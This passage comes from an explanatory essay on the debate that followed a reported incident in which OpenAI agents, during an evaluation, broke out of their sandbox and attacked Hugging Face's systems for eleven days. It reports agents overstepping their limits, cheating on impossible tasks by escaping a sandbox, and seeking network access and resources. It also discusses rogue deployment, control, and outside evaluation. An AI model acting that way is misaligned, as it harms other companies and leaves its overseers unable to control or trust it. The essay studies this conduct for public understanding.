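Besides disputing the word "rogue", these critics argue that a story about machines escaping human control can distract from the decisions of people at OpenAI, who chose the models, removed the filters, connected the package server and ignored a warning. Such a story can also make the company look like a victim of its own product, and make the product look impressive. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's first statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The statement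 did describe a partnership with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had attacked.

Astral Codex Ten replies that OpenAI would not invent an incident that forced it to pause training. Hugging Face's own records now show that the incident was not invented, but they don't resolve Hutchins's complaint about how OpenAI presented the attack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that few people seem ready to face the implications of the first publicly known attack that an AI system planned and carried out by itself.

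The sceptics are right that OpenAI was responsible, but it could be responsible and still have lost control, like a driver who falls asleep and crashes. OpenAI's carelessness doesn't change the fact that, for eleven days, its staff did not know what their agents were doing.

Astral Codex Ten criticises a different sceptical argument, which it attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen: that the attack should make people less worried because it did little damage. The blog compares this to feeling reassured about cancer because the first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison is fair in that a first case can be much milder than later ones. But the low damage does give some reassurance about these agents, which held a key that could delete Hugging Face's machines and had no reason to destroy anything. It gives much less reassurance about agents that could use destruction to further their task.

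Some people who take AI risk seriously have also warned against overclaiming. In July, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objected to the claim that the attack proved alignment training does not work. He wrote that OpenAI might not have given the models any such training, and he worried that people making the claim would look foolish if more evidence contradicted them. METR later reported that the internal research model was not a "helpful-only" version, which makes it less likely that the model had no alignment training. But OpenAI has not published enough about the training to show how well it worked.

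### What the disagreement depends on

Commentators disagree about whether the agents' intentions matter. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *The OpenAI Hack & the Question of Intent*, argues that three research ideas explain the attack equally well: agents exploiting a badly specified goal, agents seeking whatever helps with a goal, and agents that learned the wrong goal. He therefore thinks it is more useful to ask about control than intent. Forrester quotes a similar view from Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, who wrote that an agent acting against its owner's intent is "indistinguishable from an insider attack".

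They are right about defending a network during an attack, since Hugging Face shut the agents out without knowing their intentions. Intentions matter more for predicting what agents will do next, and Cotra's forecast depends on them. She gives particular weight to agents that sought internet access and other resources for general use, because agents with that habit would have a reason to set up a rogue deployment. Intentions may also matter in court. Hutchins noted that guilt under hacking law depends on whether someone knowingly broke into a system, and OpenAI's staff did not know that their agents were attacking Hugging Face.

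Commentators also disagree about how far the behaviour would carry over to other settings. Willison suspected in August that training was the explanation, since the trouble began while OpenAI was training a new model. However, the attack itself took place during an evaluation, when agents receive no training rewards. Patel asked Cotra why the agents cared about their scores at all. She answered that a model which tried hard only during training would be useless to customers, so developers would discard it. The models they keep also try hard outside training, and may continue their bad behaviour there too.

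The hacking test may still have made hacking seem more acceptable. Cotra thinks the impossible tasks mattered more, and cites an agent with an impossible biology task that also broke out of its sandbox to cheat. One case isn't enough to tell how much each condition contributed. To find out, researchers would have to run the same model on impossible tasks from different fields, but OpenAI has restricted access to it. Patel adds that the incident would still be worrying even if the hacking context were decisive, because a small share of agents working on cybersecurity could be enough to compromise an AI company's training systems.

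The attack needed both capability and carelessness, so the argument over which to blame is partly a false choice. In 2024, o1-preview also faced a broken hacking task and a misconfigured system, but it only reached the machine hosting the test. With more capable agents, similar mistakes led to a break-in at another company. Those agents would probably have done far less damage if OpenAI had stopped the run in June. Carelessness better explains why the attack happened in July, while capability better explains how far it went. Security teams can correct the carelessness quickly, but other developers' models will soon have the same capability, as OpenAI expects.

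### How much should one incident change a belief?

Part of the disagreement comes from treating the attack as evidence about AI danger in general, when it supports some hypotheses much more strongly than others. Bayes' theorem, a rule from probability theory, shows why. The odds that a hypothesis is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

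The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a reader gives a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, to the hypothesis that capable agents overstep limits under pressure. If the incident is three times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 3, or 50%. Suppose the same reader gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that agents seek lasting power for themselves. If the incident is only 1.1 times as likely when that hypothesis is true, the odds become 1.1 to 9, or about 11%.

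| Hypothesis | Belief before | Times likelier if true | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agents overstep limits under pressure | 25% | 3 | 50% |
| The same, for a reader who was nearly sure | 90% | 3 | 96% |
| Agents seek lasting power for themselves | 10% | 1.1 | 11% |

The second multiplier is small because agents that only wanted to pass their test would have behaved much the same way. Someone who thinks the agents' general interest in access is evidence of a deeper drive would choose a larger number, and much of the dispute between Cotra and the sceptics is in effect about that number.

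The middle row helps explain the different reactions to the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", while Astral Codex Ten expressed bewilderment that anyone who had read about AI risk was surprised. A reader who was already 90% sure cannot become much more sure, so a calm reaction does not mean that the evidence was weak.

### What commentators asked for, and what had been done

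Commentators first asked for more information. Three days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. It published one about a month later. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Delangue also had a commercial interest in how people saw the attack, since Hugging Face benefits when openly available models look like good defenders.

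Disclosure still depends heavily on companies' goodwill. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that the new state laws will require companies to report only the most grievous incidents. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that Altman told reporters in Washington he was open to mandatory testing before release and that independent federal auditing "makes a lot of sense". The attack hardly came up there. The early responses listed in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* include questions from Congress and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reports that California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill on independent verification of AI systems.

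Cotra wants outside checks to cover training as well as incidents. Under her proposal, companies would publish their rules for choosing training tasks and looking for loopholes in them, and experts with access to confidential details would check whether the companies followed those rules. Patel objected that companies guard their training methods as their most valuable secrets, and that clumsy rules could encourage them to hide problems. Cotra shares the worry about hiding problems. She opposes calls to stop testing models' hacking abilities, and she wants researchers to study the locked-away model under tight security.

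METR had already been trying out embedded assessments, in which outsiders work on a company's premises with data too sensitive to take off-site. These became more regular in the autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These arrangements are a clear improvement on three investigators with six days at OpenAI's offices, but the evaluators still work under contracts with the companies and have no legal power to demand access.

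The most ambitious request came in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed in late July, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist quoted by Astral Codex Ten, thinks an agreement would need treaty design, talks with China and technology for checking compliance.

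Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute dismissed the letter as too little, too late, while some investors saw it as an attempt by leading companies to win rules that protect them from competitors. Astral Codex Ten opposes any company stopping alone. It guesses this would slow the field by less than 10%, and only if the company could keep its staff and computing power from going elsewhere. It thinks the staff and computing power would more likely move to other projects, and that development would speed up.

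OpenAI paused some training after the attack and again by late September, but new models continued to appear. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were both publicly available, and Epoch AI was comparing them in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*
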